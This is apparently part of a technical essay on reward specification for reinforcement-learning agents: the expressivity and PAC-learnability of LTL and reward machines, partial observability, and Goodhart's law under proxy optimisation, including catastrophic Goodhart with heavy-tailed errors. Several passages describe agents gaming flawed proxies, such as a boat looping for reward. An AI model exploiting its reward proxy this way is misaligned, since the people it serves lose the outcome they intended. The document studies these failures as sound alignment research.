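Subramani and colleagues find that each of the two formalisms can express something that the other cannot. Shao calls LTL "highly expressive and versatile" and lists periodic tasks, sequences of conditional tasks and many safety objectives among its uses. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that some LTL objectives cannot be translated into discounted reward machines. Their result is compatible with Subramani and colleagues' finding because the two concern different kinds of expressivity.

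Alur and colleagues consider a designer who must translate the formula into a reward machine without knowing the transition probabilities. Whatever those probabilities are, the reward machine's optimal policies must also be optimal for the formula. To see why this is hard, suppose a robot should eventually reach a goal. On a quick route, it reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls into a pit. On a slow route, it has a 1% chance of success at each step and never fails permanently, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. The slow route is therefore better under LTL.

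Now suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for arriving. With a discount factor of 0.99, the quick route is worth 0.9 and the slow route 0.50. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 increases the slow route's value to 0.91, so the robot correctly takes the slow route. But if the slow route's chance of success is really 0.1% per step, its value falls back to 0.50 and the robot takes the quick route again. A designer who doesn't know this chance can't tell how high the discount factor needs to be.

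Subramani and colleagues instead let the designer, who knows the transition probabilities, choose a new objective for each environment. They compare whole rankings of policies, not just the policies at the top. Sudden jumps in value help LTL express some rankings, but it can give each run only one of two values, which prevents it from expressing others.

Shao's list is about the patterns of events that a formula can describe, and LTL cannot describe every pattern either. In 1983 Pierre Wolper showed that no LTL formula can require something at every second step while leaving the steps in between free. A reward machine with two memory states can give reward for it at every second step and ignore the other steps.

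### How much experience does the agent need?

Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, but they do not assess the trade-off between expressivity and tractability. One way to assess it is to work out how much experience an agent needs before we can be confident that its policy is good.

An objective is *PAC-learnable*, short for "probably approximately correct", if some algorithm can find a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the designer chooses. The number of samples the algorithm needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the algorithm does not know. Yang and colleagues also require the number of samples to grow no faster than a polynomial.

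They prove that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether the formula is true. The two-junction formula qualifies because two steps decide it. F goal doesn't, because a run that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps might still reach it later. G safe also doesn't, because a run that has been safe for a million steps might not stay safe.

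The proof uses two environments, and we can picture each as a closed door with two buttons. Pressing the correct button opens the door with probability p, and pressing the wrong one jams it forever with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens. Button 1 is correct in one environment and button 2 in the other, and the objective is F open. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button will eventually open the door, so the best possible value is 1 in both environments.

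Until the door opens or jams, the robot has no evidence about which button is correct. The chance of seeing either event in N presses is at most

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p = 0.0001 and 1,000 presses, the chance that the data differ between the two environments is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases, the algorithm has the same data in both, so it has to return the same policy, or choose at random in the same way. Any policy that succeeds with probability x in one environment succeeds with probability 1 − x in the other, so it can't be close to optimal in both.

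From this, Yang and colleagues derive a minimum number of samples:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For a 10% chance of error, the robot needs at least 16,094 presses if p is 0.0001 and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Both cases have the same number of states and actions. Because p can be as small as we like and the algorithm isn't given its value, no fixed number of presses is enough for every door.

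Yang and colleagues show that every LTL formula without a fixed deadline has a version of the two-button problem. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety and reachability objectives, such as G safe and F goal. Yang and colleagues also tested several existing LTL learning algorithms. In one experiment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms needed more samples to reliably find a nearly optimal policy when p was smaller.

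### Why discounting helps

A later paper, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023), gives a condition that guarantees learnability. An objective is *uniformly continuous* if, for any ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. What happens after step H can therefore change the score by at most ε.

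Discounted rewards meet this condition. If no reward is larger than r, everything after the first H steps adds at most

rγᴴ / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a run can earn up to 100 in total, but everything after step 459 adds less than 1. Discounted reward machines satisfy the same bound, because their memory affects which reward the agent gets but not how fast rewards shrink. The formula F goal ("eventually reach the goal") has no such bound. Two runs can be identical for a million steps and still score 1 and 0, because only one of them reaches the goal afterwards.

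The two buttons show what the designer gives up. Suppose the robot earns 1 when the door opens, and the discount factor is 0.99. Even if it always presses the correct button, its expected return is

p / (1 − γ(1 − p))

which is about 0.0099 when p is 0.0001. Every policy is therefore within 0.01 of the best one, and an algorithm that has to be accurate to 0.01 can return any policy at all. Discounting makes the problem learnable because a door that takes 10,000 presses to open is now worth almost nothing. A designer who really doesn't mind how long the robot takes has swapped an objective that no algorithm can reliably learn for one that doesn't match their preferences.

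The guarantee in the 2023 paper also covers learning that is infeasible in practice. Its definition drops the requirement that the number of samples grow polynomially, and the proof treats every possible history as a separate state. A world with only two states and two actions has 4⁴⁵⁹ 459-step sequences of states and actions, more than 10²⁷⁶.

A reward machine avoids this explosion if it needs few memory states, because the agent can learn over pairs of environment and memory states. Three memory states at most triple the number of states, and efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. A machine that has to record 20 turns in order is also PAC-learnable, but it may multiply the number of states by a million. LTL formulas with a fixed deadline are also learnable, but some are long. Yang and colleagues point out that requiring *a* to be true for 100 steps takes a formula with 100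 terms.

### Changing the question

Several methods avoid the impossibility result for LTL by weakening one of its assumptions.

One option is to change what the formula means. In 2017 Michael Littman and colleagues proposed *geometric LTL*, which gives each time operator a random deadline. "Eventually open the door" then means "open it before the deadline". Yang and colleagues prove that this objective is PAC-learnable, but it changes the task much as discounting does. If the deadline has a 1% chance of arriving after each press, even the best policy has only about a 1% chance of opening the stubborn door in time.

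In 2020, Alper Bozkurt and colleagues published another approach, which converts the formula into an automaton with rewards discounted by two factors. As both factors approach 1, the best policy for these rewards becomes the best policy for the formula. Yang and colleagues prove that the discounted objective is PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of factors. However, how close to 1 the factors need to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as with the quick and slow routes.

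An algorithm can also offer a weaker guarantee. One from 2019 runs within a time budget, then returns a policy and an estimate of how far that policy might be from the best one. The estimate can be as large as 1, in which case it guarantees nothing.

The remaining option is to give the algorithm more information about the environment. Earlier PAC algorithms for LTL required either the set of possible transitions or the smallest non-zero transition probability. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) presents an algorithm, ω-PAC, that requires neither. Its inputs include the number of states, the number of actions and the *ε-recurrence time*, T. For any fixed choice of action in each state, the probability is at least 1 − ε that within T steps a run will enter a group of states it can never leave and visit each of them twice.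 The first T steps are therefore usually enough to determine the run's long-term behavior.

When ε is 0.05, T is about 30,000 steps for the door with p = 0.0001 and about 30 steps with p = 0.1. T therefore supplies the information about p that the robot lacked, so ω-PAC does not contradict the impossibility result.

The algorithm builds a model of the environment from samples. In the model, an action taken in a given state leads to certain success until the algorithm has tried it there k times. This optimism makes the agent explore undersampled actions. The algorithm stops once its chosen policy can reach only well-sampled states within T steps. Perez and colleagues prove that, if k is large enough, the policy's chance of satisfying the formula is within 6ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples is polynomial in the quantities available to the algorithm,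 including T.

They tested it on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to keep visiting two particular cells forever. With the memory states added, there were 12 states and four actions, and T was 19. With ε at 0.05 and δ at 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes on a computer. A real robot taking one step a second would need more than a century, and its chance of success would only be guaranteed to be within 0.3 of the best.

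The theory may require far more samples than necessary. Perez and colleagues never saw a run on the grid end with a suboptimal policy, and on another example a much smaller k was usually enough. But a designer who uses fewer samples than the theory requires gives up the guarantee.

Finding T may also be difficult. Perez and colleagues show how to bound it using the smallest transition probability, but the bound can be enormous. In the grid, the agent has a 0.2 chance of not moving. Taking this as the smallest probability gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, while the true value of T is 19.

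### When the agent cannot see what matters

A formalism can also let the reward depend on things that the agent cannot observe. The corridor robot's reward, for example, might depend on whether anyone is sleeping near corridor A, even though the robot has no reliable way to find out. Researchers call this kind of problem a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP. The agent has to choose actions based on its *belief*, which is the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed.

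Suppose the robot has a microphone that correctly reports whether somebody is asleep 80% of the time. If it reports a sleeper, the probability of a sleeper rises from 25% to 57%. A trip through A is then worth 5.4 on average, so the robot should take B, which is worth 7. If it reports no sleeper, the probability falls to 8% and A is worth 9.4, so the robot should take A. The robot averages 8.55 per trip, compared with 8 for a robot that cannot detect sleepers and 9.25 for one that always can.

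After one reading, the robot has one of two possible beliefs. If people come and go during the night, the order of the readings matters, and 20 readings can lead to as many as 1,048,576 beliefs. A reward machine can sometimes reduce a million histories to two or three memory states because the designer knows which event matters. Here the whole sequence of readings may affect the probability, so there may be no small, exact summary.

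Planning is correspondingly harder. The best policy for an ordinary MDP can be found in polynomial time when the agent can see the state and knows the transition probabilities. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a limited number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which most computer scientists believe rules out a polynomial-time solution. In 1999 Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether some plan reaches a goal with more than a given probability.

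Reward machines can create the same difficulty if their memory depends on events that the robot can't see. For example, a machine might deduct points whenever a trip wakes somebody, with complaints going only to the designer. Deducting more for a second complaint requires only one extra memory state. The designer can state this preference in a line, but the robot has to infer the machine's memory state as well as where people are sleeping.

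These are worst-case results, and many POMDPs are much easier. The microphone problem takes a few lines of arithmetic because it has one hidden fact and one decision. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the best value of any finite POMDP as closely as the designer likes, though its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps it must consider.

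## Why does optimising even the best proxy fall short?

Suppose a designer gives an agent U, the best proxy that the chosen formalism can express, and the agent searches for the policy with the highest value under U. Goodhart's law describes the risk in this search. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

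*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can fall short of the goal. In the *regressional* effect, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the error in the proxy. In the *extremal* effect, selection reaches unusual situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal, as when the wind is too strong for the instrument that measures it. In the *causal* effect, somebody raises the proxy without advancing the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. In the *adversarial* effect, another party exploits the proxy for its own ends. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, about people who bred cobras to collect the reward for dead ones.

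Krakovna and Kumar attribute the ideal-model gap to the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable and the most fundamental of the four Goodhart effects. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that this effect isn't really Goodhart's law, because a proxy that was always imperfect need not become a worse guide at its highest values.

### The optimiser's curse

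Decision analysts have described the regressional effect under another name. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider an analyst who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post about their paper, gives a short proof. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is really best. Then

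U*(k) − U(k) ≤ U*(k) − U(m) ≤ U*(m) − U(m)

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. The estimate for m is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the left-hand side averages zero or less. The left-hand side averages exactly zero only if the analyst is certain to choose a best option and never does so because of a lucky error.

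Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values and estimation errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published. The original paper put the overestimate at only 0.22 for a gap of 1. When the gap is 0, all three options are equally good, so the analyst loses nothing by choosing any of them but is still disappointed by 0.85. With 30 equally good options, the disappointment would be 2.04.

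Options usually differ in value, and a simple model with normal distributions shows what happens then. Let

U = U* + error

where U* and the error are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose an option has U = 3. Its U* and its error add up to 3, and because they have the same distribution, neither is likely to be the larger part. Each therefore averages 1.5. In general, the expected U* is

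E[U* | U = u] = u · Var(U*) / (Var(U*) + Var(error)) = u/2

Suppose an agent chooses the option with the highest U from 100 independent options. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest U averages 3.55. On average, half of that comes from U*, so the chosen option's true value averages 1.77, while the best option's averages 2.51.

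### Overestimate and regret

The proxy scores the agent's choice at 3.55, but the choice delivers only 1.77, an overestimate of 1.77 after rounding. The best option would have delivered 2.51, so the regret is 0.73, also after rounding.

A designer who knows the variances can remove the overestimate by halving U, which makes each option's value equal to its expected U*. The chosen option's value then averages 1.77, the same as its average U*. But halving every value doesn't change the order of the options, so the agent makes the same choice and the regret is still 0.73.

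In this model, searching more options increases both the overestimate and the regret, but the agent still benefits. With 10,000 options, the overestimate is 2.72 and the regret is 1.13, while the chosen option's U* has risen from 1.77 to 2.72. The agent gets about 71% of the best available value regardless of the number of options.

An overestimate of this kind does not make the agent's choice worse, but it matters when somebody treats the proxy's value as a forecast. Suppose the designer also has a well-tested policy known to be worth 2.5. The new policy looks better, with a proxy value of 3.55, but its expected value is 1.77, so the designer should keep the old one.

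Correcting the estimates can also improve the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose option A has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 1, and option B has an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.1. Their expected values are 1.5 and 1.82, so B is better despite its lower estimate. Choosing by expected value never does worse on average than choosing by raw estimate, because for any set of estimates it picks the option with the highest expected U*.

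### When the proxy is a conditional average

In the normal model, the proxy is the truth plus noise. A reward fitted by least squares over the given states has a different structure. As with the corridors, if the designer can choose its value for each s separately, the best fit is the average U = E[U* | s]. It follows that

U* = U + error

where the error averages zero for every s. Averaging over all the values of s that have the same U gives

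E[U* | U] = E[E[U* | s] | U] = U

An option with a U of 3 is therefore worth 3 on average. When an agent picks the option with the highest U, U does not overestimate that option's average value, as long as the situations the agent meets have the same distribution as those used to fit U.

The regret remains. Suppose U and the error each have variance ½, so that U* still has variance 1. Among 100 options, the one with the highest U averages 1.77 on both U and U*, while the one with the highest U* averages 2.51 on U*. These figures are the same as for the halved proxy, because halving turned that proxy into a conditional average. The corridor reward from earlier also has regret, even though it correctly forecasts the average value of a trip.

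Krakovna and Kumar do not make this derivation, which follows from the definition of a least-squares fit and affects their account of the ideal-model gap. They give two reasons why optimising the model specification falls short. The first is that the agent will miss the policy with the highest U* if a different policy has the highest U. This is a statement about regret and is true of any proxy. The second is that selecting for U also selects for the difference between U and U*, which is false on average when U is a conditional average. The agent misses the best option because U lacks information about part of U*, and the missing part is as likely to help as to hurt.

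Whether their second reason applies depends on how "best" is defined. Even a least-squares fit can overestimate if the formalism doesn't let the designer choose each value freely. For example, suppose the office manager values one can at 0.5 and two at 0.75, and a robot has two chances to pick up a can. A Markov reward has to add up the values of the two choices. The closest fit over the four possible runs gives 0.8125 to picking up both cans, 0.4375 to picking up one and 0.0625 to picking up none. The robot picks up both, which is the right choice, so the regret is zero. But that run is worth only 0.75, so the proxy overestimates it by 0.0625.

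The flat reward at the two junctions shows the reverse. It gives every run 0.5, which is what a coin-tossing robot earns on average, so it doesn't overestimate, but the regret is 0.5. If the designer instead chooses the proxy by regret or by policy ordering, the overestimate can take any value, because neither criterion fixes the scale of the reward.

Manheim and Garrabrant's claim that the regressional effect is unavoidable needs the same qualification. In their model, the metric is the goal plus normally distributed noise, and they conclude that when the metric is large, the goal will predictably be smaller. A designer can avoid that shortfall by rescaling the metric, but rescaling cannot add the information that the metric lacks.

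To remove the overestimate, the designer must know the joint distribution of U* and U. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee fails if the designer's assumed distribution differs from the real one. If the designer assumes that true values vary more widely than they do, the correction will be too small. The night porter's data, in which corridor A always looked quiet, would cause an overestimate of this kind.

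Overestimates can also arise during training, even with a perfect reward. Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the highest estimated value in the next state. Because the estimates contain errors, that highest value tends to be too high. Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning learns two sets of estimates from different data, and uses one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. An error that makes an action look attractive in the first set therefore doesn't inflate the value taken from the second.

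### How the tails of the error decide the outcome

In the normal model, a higher U always means a higher expected U*. This result depends on the *tail* of the error, which is how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 with a probability of about 10⁻²³. A variable that exceeds x with probability x⁻²·⁵, an example of a *power law*, exceeds 10 about once in 316 draws.

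Suppose an option has a U of 10 and its U* follows a standard normal distribution. If the error is normal too, the most likely explanation is a U* of 5 and an error of 5, because two fairly large values are far more probable than one huge one. If the error follows the power law, a U* near 0 and an error near 10 is much more likely, so the high U provides almost no information about U*.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several such cases. It examines how the correlation between U and U* among the options with the highest U changes as selection becomes stricter. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* if further selection becomes useless and *strong* if it becomes harmful. In the table, U* and the error are independent.

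| U* | Error | Average U* as selection tightens | Correlation among the selected options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Rises without limit | Falls very slowly towards 0 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then stays level | Reaches 0 and stays there |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to 0.5 | Turns negative, then approaches 0 |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Rises without limit | Approaches 1 |

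A fall in the correlation between U and U* doesn't always mean a fall in U*. In the normal model with equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 overall but only about 0.19 among the top one in a million options by U. Those options still have an average U* of 3.5, compared with 0 for the population. The correlation falls because the selected options have nearly the same U, so differences in U explain little of the variation in U*.

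When the error is exponential, the average U* levels off because each extra unit of error reduces the probability by the same factor. Raising the threshold on U therefore makes options with a U* of 0 and options with a U* of 1 rarer in the same proportion. If the average error is small, the average U* stays at about 1 minus the average error.

The power-law case is the harmful one. Let U* be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the error exceed x with probability (0.01/x)²·⁵ for any x above 0.01. These numbers are slightly rounder than El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, but they give the same kind of result. The average error is only 0.017, and U and U* have a correlation of 0.999.

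| Minimum U | Share of options selected | Average U* |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 in 60 | 0.99 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 4,900 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1 in 232,000 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 in 36 million | 0.52 |

With a minimum of 1.1, an option with a U* of 1 needs an error of at least 0.1, while an option with a U* of 0 needs at least 1.1. The larger error is about 400 times rarer, so most of the selected options are good. With a minimum of 11, the two options need errors of at least 10 and 11. The larger error is only 1.27 times rarer, so U* has little effect on which options are selected.

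A proxy U that satisfied E[U* | U] = U could not fail in this way. Options with a U of at least 2 would be worth at least 2 on average, and raising the minimum could only raise that guarantee. In the example, a designer who knew both distributions could replace each U with the expected U* and would then prefer an option with a U of 1 to one with a U of 11. But estimating the expected U* at a U of 11 from data would take many examples of an option that turns up once in 36 million draws. Applying such a correction to the total return of a run would also require a formalism more expressive than a Markov reward.

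El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit: if U and U* have a correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller share of options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this rule, even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 would be unsafe for choosing fewer than the top 14%. But correlation alone can't determine a limit. There is no limit when errors are normally distributed, and in one of their power-law examples the formula gives a limit of 1 in 256, although harm begins only at about 1 in 4 million.

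### Heavy tails under a penalty

Designers often try to limit the damage from a faulty proxy by penalising the agent for moving away from an existing base policy. The usual penalty is based on *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities P that the new policy gives to outcomes with the probabilities Q under the base policy:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The agent maximises the expected proxy reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether this penalty protects U*. They call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

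The construction uses rare outcomes with very large errors. Suppose the base policy produces an error above x with probability x⁻²·⁵. An error above one million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵. A new policy raises this probability to 1 in 10,000 and otherwise behaves as before. The average proxy reward rises by more than 100, but the new policy's divergence from the base policy is only about 0.0024. If the error were standard normal, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.07.

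The new policy acts like the base policy 9,999 times out of 10,000, so its expected U* hardly changes if U* itself has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They don't claim that training must produce such a policy, since many other kinds of policy also score highly, and the agent may find one that raises U* too.

For light-tailed errors that are independent of U*, they give a more hopeful theorem: if U* has no upper limit, the best policy's expected U* grows without limit as β approaches zero. The theorem needs a stricter condition than they state, because their definition of light tails includes exponential ones. Suppose U* is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. For any β above 1, the best policy has an expected U* of 1/β. Once β falls to 1, the agent can gain without limit from the error alone and no best policy exists, so the best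 policy's expected U* never reaches 1.

### When the error depends on U*

Most of the favourable results assume that the error is independent of U*. The weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every value of U* isn't enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which U* is standard normal and the proxy is exact unless U* lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2.

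An option can reach a U of 10 by having a U* of 10, or by having an ordinary U* and a large error. The second is more than 10¹⁶ times as likely. Among options with a U of at least 10, the average U* is about 0.57. Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises, but the limit should be 1, because options with a U* near the top of its range need slightly smaller errors to reach the threshold. Either way, U* stops improving even though both tails are light.

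El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where optimising the proxy makes the expected U* fall without limit. The error again averages zero at every value of U*, and its variance is constant, but its tail is thicker where U* is worse. Strict selection therefore favours the worst outcomes, where the tail is thickest.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If U* and the error are jointly normal and U* has the larger variance, the expected U* rises without limit as selection on the proxy U gets stricter, whatever the correlation between U* and the error. They call this *benign* because the goal still improves even though the proxy loses its correlation with it. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, which is too broad. A proxy that helps under mild selection also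 helps under strict selection if the variables are jointly normal, because the expected U* is then a linear function of U, but in Kwa and colleagues' example the relationship is curved.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case has an exponential U* and a power-law error that tends to be large when U* is small. As selection tightens, the expected U* falls towards 0, its lowest possible value. It falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, because a large error is then stronger evidence that U* is tiny, even though such errors are rarer. If the probability of an error above x is 1/x², options with a U above 100 have an average U* of about 10⁻⁴. If the probability is 1/x⁴, the average is about 10⁻⁸.

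The two papers use "strong" differently. Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve it for cases where the goal falls to its minimum. The independent power-law example would count as weak under their definition, because the average U* returns to 0.5.

### Policies share their errors

An agent's policies can share choices, so their errors are not independent. Suppose a robot passes ten junctions with four choices at each, and U adds up the values of its choices. Each choice has its own U* and its own error, all independent and standard normal. The robot has 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, but each policy's error is the sum of ten errors from the same set of 40. Two policies that differ at one junction share nine-tenths of their error variance.

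| | A million independent options | The robot's policies |
|---|---|---|
| Highest U | 21.8 | 14.6 |
| U* of that choice | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Highest U* | 15.4 | 10.3 |
| Overestimate | 10.9 | 7.3 |
| Regret | 4.5 | 3.0 |

Treating the policies as independent overstates both losses by about half. An error shared by all four choices at a junction would cause no regret, because it would cancel out when the choices are compared.

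If the agent can return to a state where the reward is too high, it collects the same error again and again. With a discount factor of 0.9, an excess of 1 on every step adds up to a discounted total of 10. The boat that looped in the harbour found a policy like this, and averaging over many states does not protect against it.

Tail theorems also need care here, because bounded rewards give bounded discounted returns, so neither the return nor its error can have a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this for any finite set of outcomes and treat heavy tails as an approximation over the range that matters. The result then depends on whether the agent can reach the region where U* declines before it reaches the highest possible U. In the power-law example, the decline began just above a U of 1.

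### Is the strong form the default?

Maier and colleagues use the results of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka to argue that strong Goodhart is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI systems under continued optimisation. In strong Goodhart, U and U* become negatively correlated and further optimisation lowers the expected U*. They reason that avoiding it requires the error to have a thinner tail than U*. Developers can't write U* down, so they can't measure the error's tail. A thin tail seems unlikely because human preferences have many aspects that a proxy leaves unconstrained, and the error can grow along any of them.

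The condition at the start of this argument is too strict. If U* and the error are independent and normal, and the error has four times the variance, the error has the thicker tail, but the expected U* given U is still U/5, which rises with U. If U* is bounded and the error is exponential, the error again has the thicker tail, but further selection neither helps nor harms. Majka and El-Mhamdi's case, in which U* and the error are dependent, shows that a thinner tail can even make matters worse, so tail thickness alone doesn't determine the outcome.

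Having many unconstrained aspects also doesn't imply a heavy tail. If the total error is the sum of many small independent errors, it will tend to be roughly normal. The argument is stronger if the agent can push one neglected aspect to an extreme in exchange for a higher proxy value. Maier and colleagues mention such trade-offs, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that they can be ruinous. But that proof depends on what the agent can exchange for what and how low the neglected aspects can fall, not on a heavy tail.

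There is little direct evidence. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared mostly light-tailed, though this doesn't establish that their errors are independent of what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a content recommender whose designers underestimate how much its recommendations change a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, predicted and actual satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The best version had an actual score of 56,539, while the version with the highest predicted score had an actual score of 986.

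Much of that dramatic failure comes from the scoring formula. Satisfaction in each round is 1 divided by the sum of a tiny constant and the squared distance between the recommendation and the user's current taste. A perfect match scores 100,000, and a miss by 0.1 scores about 100. One nearly perfect recommendation can therefore outweigh all the others, which makes extreme scores common. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that the simulation isn't compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice.

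Not knowing the tail of the error is a reason to doubt that optimisation is safe, but it isn't evidence that the tail is heavy. Maier and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that developers can't tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm. Data from ordinary behaviour can show that U* rises with U over the observed range, but all the examples above, benign or harmful, can look alike in that range. This uncertainty and a large enough possible loss are sufficient to justify their proposal to limit optimisation, for instance by stopping training early.

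## Can this gap be told apart from a badly written reward?

An engineer whose robot misbehaves needs to know whether to rewrite the reward or change the formalism. Krakovna and Kumar attribute the ideal-model gap to regressional effects and the model-design gap to extremal ones, which suggests a way to tell. If they are right, a limited formalism should lower U* by a modest and fairly predictable amount, while a collapse in U* should point to a mistake in the reward.

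### Does each gap have its own Goodhart effect?

Designers usually try to write a proxy that peaks at the outcome with the highest U*. In specification gaming, that outcome is only a local peak of the proxy, and the agent finds a higher peak at an outcome the designer never considered. Krakovna and Kumar classify this as extremal, along with side effects such as the broken vase. In the ideal-model gap, the designer has made no mistake, but even the best available proxy peaks at a different outcome from the one with the highest U*.

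They doubted this division themselves, writing that a poorly chosen formalism might deviate systematically from the ideal and so cause extremal effects too. A small example shows that this can happen.

Suppose the value of a delivery robot's speed v is U* = 6v − v², which peaks at 9 when v = 3. The formalism allows only rewards that are a constant plus a weight times the speed. People have watched the robot at speeds 0, 1 and 2, where U* is 0, 5 and 8. The best least-squares fit is 4v + ⅓, which has a correlation of 0.99 with U* at those speeds. Because this reward increases with speed, a robot that can reach a speed of 10 will do so, and U* drops to −40. This is an extremal effect, even though no other reward of this form fits the observations better.

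The answer changes if "best" means lowest regret. A negative weight makes the robot stand still, which gives a U* of 0, the highest value any non-zero weight can achieve. Under this definition, 9 of the 49 points lost at full speed are due to the formalism and 40 to the designer's choice of a positive weight. Under the least-squares definition, all 49 are due to the formalism.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes implies that, under its conditions, if every reward the formalism allows must leave out some attributes and increase with the rest, all of them can lead to catastrophe, however carefully the designer writes them. But a catastrophe doesn't prove that the formalism left something out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends their model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which catastrophic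 proxies can still exist.

The mapping also fails in the other direction. A designer who misjudges the value of each option by a small random amount will cause a typical regressional effect, even though a better reward was available.

The two are hard to tell apart partly because Manheim and Garrabrant define extremal effects broadly. One of their two subtypes is a *change in regime*, where the proxy is right in the observed region but its relationship to the goal is different elsewhere. The other is *model insufficiency*, where somebody has simplified the proxy, for example by fitting a low-degree polynomial because the higher terms were small in the data. The speed reward has this fault. They think a better estimator would fix it, but a designer who has to use the given formalism can't switch to one.

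*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems for agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the two effects to interpolation and extrapolation. That seems a better way to divide them, because whether an effect is extremal depends on how far the agent moves from the situations the proxy was based on. A limited formalism and a careless designer can each do damage both near those situations and far from them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that the harm also depends on the tail of the error distribution, and the definition of the ideal-model gap doesn't guarantee that this tail is thin.

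Observed behaviour may not even reveal the type of effect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a learned reward that favours long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by this reward produces longer answers that are no better. This effect is causal, but according to the paper, it would probably look much like a regressional one in the paper's experiments.

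### Disputes over the categories

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* favors dropping the regressional category, which covers cases like a team that picks basketball players by height alone and misses the best player, who may be only 6′3″. The post's preferred definition of Goodhart's law covers only losses beyond this "irreducible error". Under that definition, the speeding robot's collapse would still be a Goodhart effect, but the corridor robot's regret of 1.25 would not, since no reward over corridors could have avoided it. In a reply, Manheim said his paper with Garrabrant had already made some of the categories clearer, and conceded that the adversarial one needed more work.

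A forum post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis, classifies the failures by their cause. An optimiser can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), about the form of that effect (function), or about the random part (randomness). Extremal effects are a special case of errors in function. Regressional effects occur when an action affects the measure directly as well as through the target. A mistake about purely additive noise is mild in this scheme, because it doesn't change which action is best. The scheme has no separate category for the limits of a formalism, which could cause errors in structure or function.

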